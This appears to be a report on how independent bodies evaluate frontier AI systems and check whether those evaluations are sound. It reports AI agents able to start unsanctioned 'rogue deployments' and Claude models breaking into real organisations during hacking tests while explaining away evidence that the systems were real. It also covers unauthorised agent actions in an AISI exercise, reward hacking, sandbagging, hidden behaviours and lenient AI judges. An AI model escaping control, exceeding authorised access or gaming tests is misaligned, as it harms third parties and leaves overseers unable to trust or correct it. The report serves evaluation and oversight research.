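The body should agree in advance which events trigger a new evaluation, or it will have to argue about each one. An older proposal from AISI calls for repeating tests when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training. It also calls for new tests when a developer adds a tool or lets customers train the model further, and when outsiders find ways to get better performance from existing models. The list should also include the start of internal use and any serious incident.

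METR tried out the deep review in early 2026 with its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR designed it as a review of whole companies that could be repeated regardless of what they released. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this much more promising for assessing risks from misalignment than examining one model at its release. A second exercise ran from August to October, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In the first exercise, a company could withdraw without anyone disclosing that it had taken part. That may have helped METR recruit the four companies, but a repeated review is much less useful if a company can drop out silently in a bad year.

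Automated checks produce false alarms. Suppose the body tracks five measures on each of eight systems, and each measure crosses its alarm threshold by chance on 1 percent of nights. That makes 5 × 8 × 365 × 0.01, or 146 false alarms a year. If the body responds only when a measure crosses the threshold two nights running, and the nights are independent, it should get one or two false alarms a year, but it will learn of real changes a day later.

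People also have to take monitors' warnings seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faults in training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Findings that expire

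METR's first Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so relying on the second conclusion a year later would be risky.

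Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions behind it, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system, and to define which changes would require a new evaluation. The developer would warn the auditor of coming changes, and if an assumption failed, the finding would automatically lose its status until someone reviewed it. A simpler alternative is to give each finding a fixed expiry date.

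Suppose the shop retests its refund agent and finds that it no longer refunds more than $100 on an order without approval. The shop might record the finding like this.

| Assumption | How the shop checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has not changed the model or its instructions | A nightly comparison of versions | The shop suspends the finding until the agent passes the test again |
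| The payment software adds up refunds by order | A nightly attempt to send two payments of $70 from a dummy account | The shop withdraws the finding and staff review every large refund |
| Customers make the same kinds of claim as in the test | A monthly reading of 50 random conversations | The evaluator writes new test conversations for the claims it had not covered |
| The test is less than 11 weeks old | The calendar | The finding lapses |

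A lapsed finding may still be true, but the evidence for it is no longer good enough. The shop should then go back to having staff review refunds in the evenings, as it did before the finding.

Other fields use versions of this rule. An organisation with an information security certificate has to maintain its controls, and an aviation organisation has to seek an amendment to its approval if it changes too much to meet the requirements. AI systems change more often, and sometimes gradually. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed how large a change must be before it requires a new evaluation. If every small update counts, findings will lapse so often that people ignore the notices, but a developer allowed to decide which updates count can call an awkward change minor.

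A time limit protects against changes that nobody reports. Suppose the supplier updates the agent every week, and 2 percent of updates change its behaviour enough to matter. The chance that no such change has happened after *n* weeks is 0.98ⁿ, which is 80 percent after 11 weeks and 59 percent after 26. A shop that wants at least 80 percent confidence would choose the 11-week limit in the table. The shop could estimate the 2 percent figure from its record of repeated tests, but it would need many months of results.

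### A year's work for twelve people

An evaluator that starts reviewing whole companies will probably have less time for individual models. METR lists nine reports on individual models in 2025 but only two in 2026 up to early December, alongside its two company-wide exercises.

METR's projects also give rough figures for planning. Its November assessment of Anthropic took roughly 140 working days. METR's *Updates* describes a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that took two people three weeks, or 30 working days. Incident investigations vary more. The six-day Hugging Face investigation that Greenblatt summarised needed three people, while METR's agreement to investigate incidents at Anthropic runs for eight weeks and allows for an extension.

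A hypothetical body of twelve staff covers four developers. It follows eight systems, the main public product and the most capable internal model at each developer. Nine of the staff are evaluators, and the other three are a director, a security engineer and an administrator. Each evaluator has about 200 working days a year after leave, illness and training, which gives the body about 1,800 evaluator days. It plans two triggered reviews per system and reserves a fifth of its evaluators' time for incidents, enough for three investigations that each take three people eight weeks.

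| Work | Planned days | Days the year demands | Days spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep reviews, 140 days each | 560 (4 reviews) | 560 (4) | 420 (3) |
| Triggered reviews, 30 days each | 480 (16 reviews) | 600 (20) | 480 (16) |
| Automated checks, 20 days per system | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Repairing and replacing tests | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Incident investigations, 120 days each | 360 (3 investigations) | 480 (4) | 480 (4) |
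| Total | 1,800 | 2,040 | 1,780 |

Four extra triggers and one extra incident leave the body 240 days short. The body should expect years like this. If triggers arrived at random and averaged 16 a year, about one year in five would have 20 or more. Releases may also come close together. If each triggered review takes three people two weeks, three releases in the same fortnight would occupy every evaluator.

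The body decided in January what it would drop. It postpones the deep review of the developer that has changed least, and leaves four minor triggers, such as a faster version of an existing product, to the automated checks. It publishes both decisions and lets the affected findings expire on schedule. The postponed review will use 140 days of next year's time, so if demand stays this high, the body should cover three developers instead of four.

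The days set aside for repairing tests are tempting to cut, because outsiders may not notice the damage for months. Anthropic had a similar problem by spring 2026, when it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month to catch up. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its main training mix for faults.

### Replacing a worn-out test

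SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard measure of how well AI models write software. OpenAI published it in August 2024 with 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidates. The model reads a bug report and the existing code, then writes a repair that has to pass tests it cannot see. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026, either because progress had slowed or because the benchmark could no longer measure it.

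OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, such as hidden tests that required a particular function name missing from the bug report.

That is 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent, so a model scoring 80.9 percent would have had almost no room to improve. The audit covered problems that models tended to fail, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably well below 59.4 percent.

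The answers had also leaked into training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. Each model recalled details of some problems or their original fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A higher score could therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. Its evidence for the change is strong, but it competes on these benchmarks, and a developer that can choose when to abandon a test could do so when it starts losing. An independent evaluator should write its retirement rules before it sees the scores. It might retire a test when any of the following happens:

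- The best systems pass 95 percent of the sound items.
- An audit finds serious flaws in more than 5 percent of all items.
- A model can reproduce a hidden answer.
- Systems do clearly better on published items than on private ones.

To apply the last rule, the evaluator can write 400 items and randomly choose 200 to publish, so that the two halves are about equally hard. If a system passes 92 percent of the public items and 78 percent of the private ones, the gap is about four times its standard error and is probably due to a leak rather than chance. Private items also become less reliable with use, because testing a model through its developer's service sends the items to the developer. The evaluator therefore needs a reserve of unused items.

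Before retiring a test, the evaluator should run it alongside its replacement on the same systems. These results are invented.

| Refund agent | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 88% | 41% |
| 2025 version | 95% | 60% |
| 2026 version | 97% | 78% |

Without this overlap, the agent's score would have appeared to fall from 95 to 78 percent if the evaluator had switched tests in 2026, and progress would have appeared to almost stop if it had kept only the old test. METR likewise used older models when it prepared a new version of its time-horizon estimates. The evaluator has to keep access to old versions of the agent, since the developer may withdraw them.

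Scores can also stop being comparable even when the test items stay the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes that Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded the software around the models in February 2026. A rise in scores that month could have come from the upgrade rather than from better models.

### Money, staff and security

An evaluator can't promise a review in two years' time if its funding ends in December. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is large compared with the needs it described in late 2025, when it said each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million the following year (METR, 2025).

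METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. Multi-year funding should therefore be enough to cover model use if free access ends.

A small body also depends heavily on individuals. If one of nine evaluators resigns, it loses 11 percent of its working days and perhaps the only person who knows how to run a particular test. At least two people should be able to run each test, even though training the second takes time away from reviews.

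Evaluators are targets for theft because they hold developers' secrets and have access to unreleased models. In February 2026, METR described its security measures, including strict login rules and limits on which transcripts each researcher could read (METR, 2026). The next month, an attacker stole a key that gave access to METR's account for public models.

According to METR (2026), a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a fault in an AI-written app had silently disabled the login check. An attacker asked an agent for a key and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. The credits were free, so there was also no natural spending limit.

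In May, attackers probed METR's public systems while a bug in its transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data. Someone had mistakenly stored data from sensitive models in the same database. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and added spending alerts where it could. Both failures occurred where its strictest controls didn't apply, so a security review should include researchers' side projects and public tools.

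### When a test causes an accident

Tests can also harm people not involved in them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an environment run by Irregular had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

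The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day it saw the first signs, and notified the organisations four days later. The two it could reach had not detected the intrusions.

Anthropic soon had to revise its first findings. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that its first search had missed, and this led it to a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Its pre-release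 tests had given no sign of misconduct this severe, so it added tests for it.

AISI also had an accident in July. It had deliberately given the agents internet access for a hacking exercise, which it ran 122 times. AISI found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across 10 of those runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

Anthropic paused outside evaluators' hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. The test environment must have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should have the model try to escape under close supervision. The evaluator should also check that the exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution elsewhere. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet"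 rather than claim that there is no access. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

These precautions are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides whether an evaluator has met them, so it could use them to delay unwelcome tests. An independent check of the test environment would reduce that risk. The precautions also take time. If they added three days to each of 16 triggered reviews, the twelve-person body would need another 48 days, but it had only 20 left.

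## Checking whether an evaluation is sound

An evaluator can finish on time and within budget and still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the severe misconduct that the company later found in its hacking exercises. To catch such errors, someone has to evaluate the evaluation, a practice specialists call meta-evaluation.

### Where meta-evaluation comes from

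Evaluators of social programmes faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Meta-Evaluation Revisited* (2009), Michael Scriven recalls inventing the term "meta-evaluation" in a report to the Urban Institute, an American research organisation that had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and couldn't compare them. He published his first article on the subject in 1969. Scriven likens meta-evaluation to peer review. Most evaluators work as consultants and send their reports straight to the client, without the independent reading that a journal article gets.

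Scriven advises reviewers to look for serious faults before minor ones ("check the pulse before trimming the nails"). A reviewer who works through a report line by line may correct many details without noticing that the evaluator studied the wrong thing. A complete meta-evaluation would recheck the data, the values behind the standard, the design, the analysis and the conclusions. Reviewers rarely do all of this, but Scriven thinks checking even one is much better than checking none.

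Scriven recommends choosing a "smart enemy" or a tough rival as the reviewer, perhaps whoever came second for the contract. A rival has more reason to look for faults and probably starts from different assumptions. The client should receive the reviewer's final judgement unaltered. Scriven suggests budgeting roughly $1,000 to check a $10,000 evaluation. At that ratio, checking a basic AI audit, which Brundage and colleagues priced at $300,000 to $600,000, would cost $30,000 to $60,000.

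A reviewer can use the *Program Evaluation Standards*, published by the Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation (JCSEE). The third edition, from 2010, contains 30 standards in five groups. Utility is about whether an evaluation meets the needs of the people who will use it, and feasibility is about whether it is practical and efficient. Propriety covers fairness, legality and conflicts of interest. Accuracy is about whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The accountability standards require evaluators to document and examine their own work, and encourage outside meta-evaluation.

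### A checklist for AI evaluations

The table adapts the five groups to AI and lists them in the order a reviewer should work through them. If an evaluation fails one of the first two checks, the reviewer should stop and report the failure before moving on to the rest.

| Check | Question | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose (utility) | Does the evaluation address the decision that someone has to make? | The shop wants to end evening reviews, so the test needs evening claims |
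| 2. Standard (utility) | Who chose the standard, and whose interests does it leave out? | The supplier's claim ignored customers with valid claims that the agent refuses |
| 3. Conduct (feasibility and propriety) | Was the evaluator independent, was the test safe, and was the cost reasonable? | The supplier should not choose which of several reports to publish |
| 4. Measurement (accuracy) | Does the test measure the property in question? | The evaluator must add up refunds by order |
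| 5. Scoring (accuracy) | Do the scorers agree, and do they catch known breaches? | A reviewer slips some split refunds into the transcripts |
| 6. Real use (accuracy) | Does the result hold outside the test? | The payment provider's records should show a similar rate |
| 7. Inference (accuracy) | Do the separate findings together support the conclusion? | A test of the agent alone can't show what staff review will catch |
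| 8. Record (accountability) | Could someone else repeat the work? | The report gives the agent's version, its instructions and every conversation |

Scriven warns that people can go through a checklist as a ritual and miss what matters. Having two people apply the checklist separately helps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used this approach to judge how well AI companies report their tests of chemical and biological risk. For most of the tests, two analysts independently compared the company's account with a list of criteria and noted the passages that supported each verdict. They settled their differences in a meeting with a third analyst, then sent the results to the companies for comment.

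### Four properties of a good measurement

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a failure that an earlier study found in a benchmark for AI agents, where agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. Refusing the customer was probably the correct outcome in many of those tasks. A refund agent that never paid anyone would likewise always stay below $100. An evaluator can easily expose this fault by running a do-nothing agent through the test. METR had a harder version of the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted cheating.

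A test can also measure the right property but cover only part of it, which specialists call a lack of content validity. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

An evaluation has predictive validity if its scores predict what the system will do later. Evaluators can check this only by recording a prediction and comparing it with what happens, as Williams and colleagues did with replayed conversations. Most tests have no such record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so users discovered the difference only after release.

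A measurement is reliable if a second measurement would agree with it. The refund agent's preference for enforcing the 30-day limit was not reliable, because it changed with the order of the options. But a reliable measurement can still be wrong. A scorer that approves every transcript will give the same result each time, even for transcripts it should reject.

Generalisation, or external validity, is the extent to which a result holds for other users, tasks and set-ups. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether a model chose from listed answers or wrote its own, and the format could reverse the ranking of models. Simulated customers can also affect results. Caban describes an experiment on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in which the agents' success rates varied by up to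 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The shop should therefore check its simulated results against real customers, including those who write little English.

Some of these properties are already formal requirements. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice expects model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if it supports a conclusion about the cases it covered.

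### Two reviews of the evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers deal with validity. They used keywords and a language model to find likely candidates among 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark. Branford and Kraft cite this review on contested definitions.

Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27.0 percent, the makers chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain. For example, a benchmark might reuse a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners would have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well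 it handles larger numbers.

The true position may be worse than 53.4 percent suggests, because the reviewers also counted papers that offered only an argument that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024, so it covers few of the agent tests that evaluators now rely on.

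*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) used a rubric to grade 19 studies. Loss of control here means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Three of the researchers separately rated each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and the majority rating was used. A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary ratings made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found.

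The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments, and was also weakly plausible. The two studies of autonomous replication gave opposing results, so that evidence was speculative. No study had high external validity.

Some verdicts depended heavily on how strict the raters were. They judged situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation, to be "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made this "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". This verdict is also out of date, because the studies covered only systems released up to mid-2025 and there is now evidence of evaluation awareness in newer models.

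Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have no responsible way to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous behaviours. An evaluator can't, for example, release a model onto the internet to find out whether it will copy itself. Weak ratings for external validity are therefore a poor reason for regulators to do nothing, because they might get stronger evidence only from an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

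### Sound findings that don't fit together

Several sound findings can still lead to an unsound conclusion. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a hypothetical case from legal research. A model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in memos drafted by an AI application that searches a legal database. Both results may be true. But if the application misses a controlling case in 20 percent of requests, and the lawyers aren't instructed to search for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos will be defective in a way that neither study measured.

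Reynolds recommends describing where one study ends and the next begins under five headings:

- the object tested, such as a bare model or a complete product with human review
- the population of cases
- the conditions of use
- the outcome measured
- the period covered

If the two descriptions differ under any heading, the evaluator needs separate evidence to connect them. Even if they match under every heading, the studies' assumptions must be compatible, including assumptions about anything that makes an effect larger or smaller. The final conclusion must also account for the uncertainty in each study and for any data or models the studies share.

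An invented example shows how a chain can fail even when all five headings match. Staff at the shop review the decisions of two refund agents, each of which handles 1,000 claims. The old agent makes 90 errors and staff catch 88. The new agent makes 10, but its mistakes look so reasonable that staff catch only 2. Staff have caught 90 of the 100 errors, so the shop might expect a tenth of the new agent's errors, or just one, to get through. In fact 8 do, compared with 2 from the old agent. The correct calculation for each agent is

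P(uncaught error) = P(error) × P(staff miss it, given an error by that agent)

The shop had used the average miss rate for both agents in place of the last term.

Caban also multiplies, but to estimate how much validity remains after an evaluation loses some at each stage. If the tasks lose 30 percent of what the test should capture, the simulated users 20 percent and the scoring 25 percent, then 42 percent remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42). Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. The calculation is useful for showing how small losses accumulate, but the refund example shows why nobody should treat the result as a measurement.

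Measuring the final result is often better than working through the chain. The shop could take a random sample of refund decisions after staff review and count the remaining errors. That would show whether this shop's procedure works, though not whether the agent would do well elsewhere. Reynolds describes a case where this would have helped. Legal-research companies advertised their products as free of hallucinations based on how the products were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries.

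Most of the argument rests on hypothetical cases, and Reynolds concedes that older theories of validity can already accommodate it. It is useful in practice because it requires a reviewer to write down each link between studies, where evidence from different organisations is most likely to be mismatched.

### Three kinds of scorer, one set of conversations

The same conversation can pass or fail depending on who scores it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) tested this on tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Two OpenAI models each attempted 90 tasks three times in each of four set-ups, producing 2,160 conversations.

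Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database with the correct one. An AI judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. A trace check uses no AI model and tests whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred.

The AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it scored a conversation twice, but agreed with native scoring only 56.2 percent of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed. To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any scorer's verdict. They found 55 that were correct in every respect and 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy.

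| Scorer | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Trace check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy document | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 58% | 0 | 40 |

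The weaker judge readily passed polite conversations. Given the policy document, the stronger judge caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures, so it had become stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

The trace check did well for something so simple, but it missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions that the people who labelled the conversations found about whether or how to change the database. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The trace check would also pass the refund agent when it splits a $140 refund, because the shop does owe the customer money. The check works only if someone has specified in advance which requests call for a change.

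The transcripts also revealed the cause of a fault in one of the safeguards, which overall success rates would not have shown. Im had added software to check each change before the agent made it, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one case, the software rejected a valid request five times because it read only the first 800 characters of each message and the order's status came later.

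Eleven forbidden changes are too few for precise comparisons. The two people who labelled the conversations were Im and a colleague from the same organisation. But the finding that AI judges are too lenient fits other evidence. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, people checked two AI judges' verdicts on agents in nine languages. On average, one judge disagreed with the people about 23 percent of the time and the other about 28 percent, and the judges were more lenient in most languages.

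An AI judge may also favour models from its own company. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the ranking of models changed when the researchers excluded, for each model, the judge from the same company, but the estimate of favouritism towards GPT-5.5 was too uncertain to rule out none. Using a judge from another company is an easy precaution. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends checking any automated scorer against human judgements on a representative sample.

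### How much agreement is luck

Human raters also disagree, and a simple percentage of agreement can hide how much. Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts and each flags 10 as deceptive. If they give the same verdict on 90, they flagged only 5 of the same transcripts.

| | Second rater flags it | Second rater doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First rater doesn't | 5 | 85 | 90 |
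| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Agreement of 90 percent sounds excellent, but most transcripts are plainly harmless, and two people flagging 10 at random would also agree on most of them. Both would flag a given transcript with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and neither would with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would therefore agree 82 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

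κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raters in the example flagged 15 transcripts between them and agreed on only 5. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on 100 transcripts. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77.

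A widely used scale labels 0.44 "moderate", but Caban points out that researchers developed it for behavioural science and that it has no special authority for AI. Caban proposes minimums for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure: 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be released. These thresholds are also only proposals, but they make the required agreement depend on the consequences of a mistake.

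Kappa also depends on how common the flagged behaviour is. If each rater had flagged 50 transcripts and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80. Im's two labellers disagreed about policy compliance, so they discussed the criteria and judged the conversations again. Their agreement rose from 65.0 to 74.2 percent, but kappa was still only 0.306 because both now marked more conversations as compliant, which raised chance agreement. A report should therefore include the full table of verdicts alongside kappa.

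Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between raters corrected for chance, suits only two fixed raters who both score every item. Caban recommends other measures, such as Krippendorff's alpha, when the panel changes or scores are missing. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, Caban found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover particular problems, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

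### Replication, planted faults and parallel teams

High agreement among raters doesn't show that an evaluation is sound if they all share the same mistake. Three stronger checks can reveal errors that an evaluator cannot detect in its own work.

In a blind replication, a second team answers the same question without seeing the first team's results. It might rescore the old transcripts, rerun the old tests or design new ones from the claim and the standard. New tests can expose more kinds of error, but they make it harder to work out why results differ. The shop would give the second team the refund agent and the two thresholds.

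The second team should also do its own analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and separate runs often reached opposite conclusions. Developers rarely commit to replication of any kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25 percent on this criterion because the company promised to work with outside evaluators only when it thought deeper testing was warranted.

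One way to test an evaluator is to plant known faults in the material and count how many the evaluator finds. Suppose a reviewer plants 20 split refunds among the shop's transcripts, and the scorers catch 16, or 80 percent. If they also find 12 real ones, the best estimate of the number of real split refunds is 12 / 0.8 = 15. With only 20 planted faults, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

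The estimate also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator look for those behaviours with different tools. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had implanted the behaviour, and it caught models trained on synthetic documents more easily than those trained on examples of the behaviour. The catch rate for planted faults may therefore be a poor predictor of the catch rate for faults that arise in ordinary training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that a blind exercise with a single team can't produce a catch rate, because the team can't repeat it without knowing what to expect.

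Parallel teams look for problems in the same system separately and then compare their lists. The overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many problems both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the problems, its 15 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

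Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 problems, so about 5 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects an inspection missed, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes.

The method assumes that a problem found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. Teams that think alike break this assumption because they notice the same things. If the overlap rose to 14, the estimate would be 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21, which is the number of problems the teams had already found between them. They would appear to have found everything, even if there were 30 more problems of a kind that neither team had thought to look for. Comparing the two lists would not reveal those problems.

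False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If 5 of the first team's 20 problems aren't real, and the second team didn't report them, the corrected estimate is 15 × 15 / 10, or 22.5, instead of 30. The teams should confirm each problem before they compare lists. They also have to decide when two reports describe the same problem.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from all of them. In simulations that broke the method's assumptions by making some kinds of action more likely to go unrecorded, the true number fell inside the estimated range only 18.7 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent. Because the output gives no sign that the assumptions have failed, Theodoro recommends checking them against the design of the system.

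For evaluation teams, that means asking how alike they are. Two teams that use the same AI model to read transcripts may not be very independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided about as much independent information as two votes. Pairing a team that reads transcripts with one that examines the model's internals makes more sense than adding a third team of transcript readers. Unless the teams really differ, the estimated total is best treated as a minimum.

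### Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is a meta-evaluation of the developer's own alignment tests. Transluce's staff were due to begin six weeks of work in early December 2026, so there are no findings yet. They will review the tests' scope and quality, and assess how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without achieving the task's purpose.

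With this access, Transluce should be able to do several of the checks above, because it can read transcripts and the models' unedited reasoning and run some of its own tests. For example, it could reread a sample of transcripts that OpenAI's scorers had marked as honest, or run a separate test of deception on the same model and see whether the results agree.

Predictive validity will probably be harder to assess, because the published terms don't mention records of how customers use the models. Transluce will also see only selected evaluations, so a good result would not show that the rest are sound. OpenAI's redactions may keep some of the evidence from readers, but Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard.

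### What readers need to check a report

Outside readers can check only what the evaluator wrote down. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard record for evaluations, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Its five parts cover the evaluation's design, preparation, the run itself, later use and maintenance, and publication. Software fills in much of the record from existing databases. It also shows whether a score comes with the settings needed to reproduce it, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with others.

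The record also lists the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind a headline score, because a claim that a model scored 99 percent on "MATH" might refer to any of several sets of problems.

Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these entries, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. That figure could be too high, because some of the missing details may be in reports that the databases don't include. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers usually can't tell whether another evaluator would have got a different score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold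 in 51.9 percent of cases.

Reports that found nothing wrong need extra detail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that they state the harm in question, how hard the testers tried to produce it, what counted as one trial, and how similar repeated answers to the same prompt were. The last item lets readers correct for repeated runs. If an evaluator makes *n* runs in total, with *m* runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same task, the effective number of runs is

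*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 30 tasks are repeated ten times each, and the results of runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 / 5.5, or about 55 independent runs. A report that mentioned only "300 clean runs" would make the sample seem more than five times as large as it effectively is.

### Testing an assurance framework

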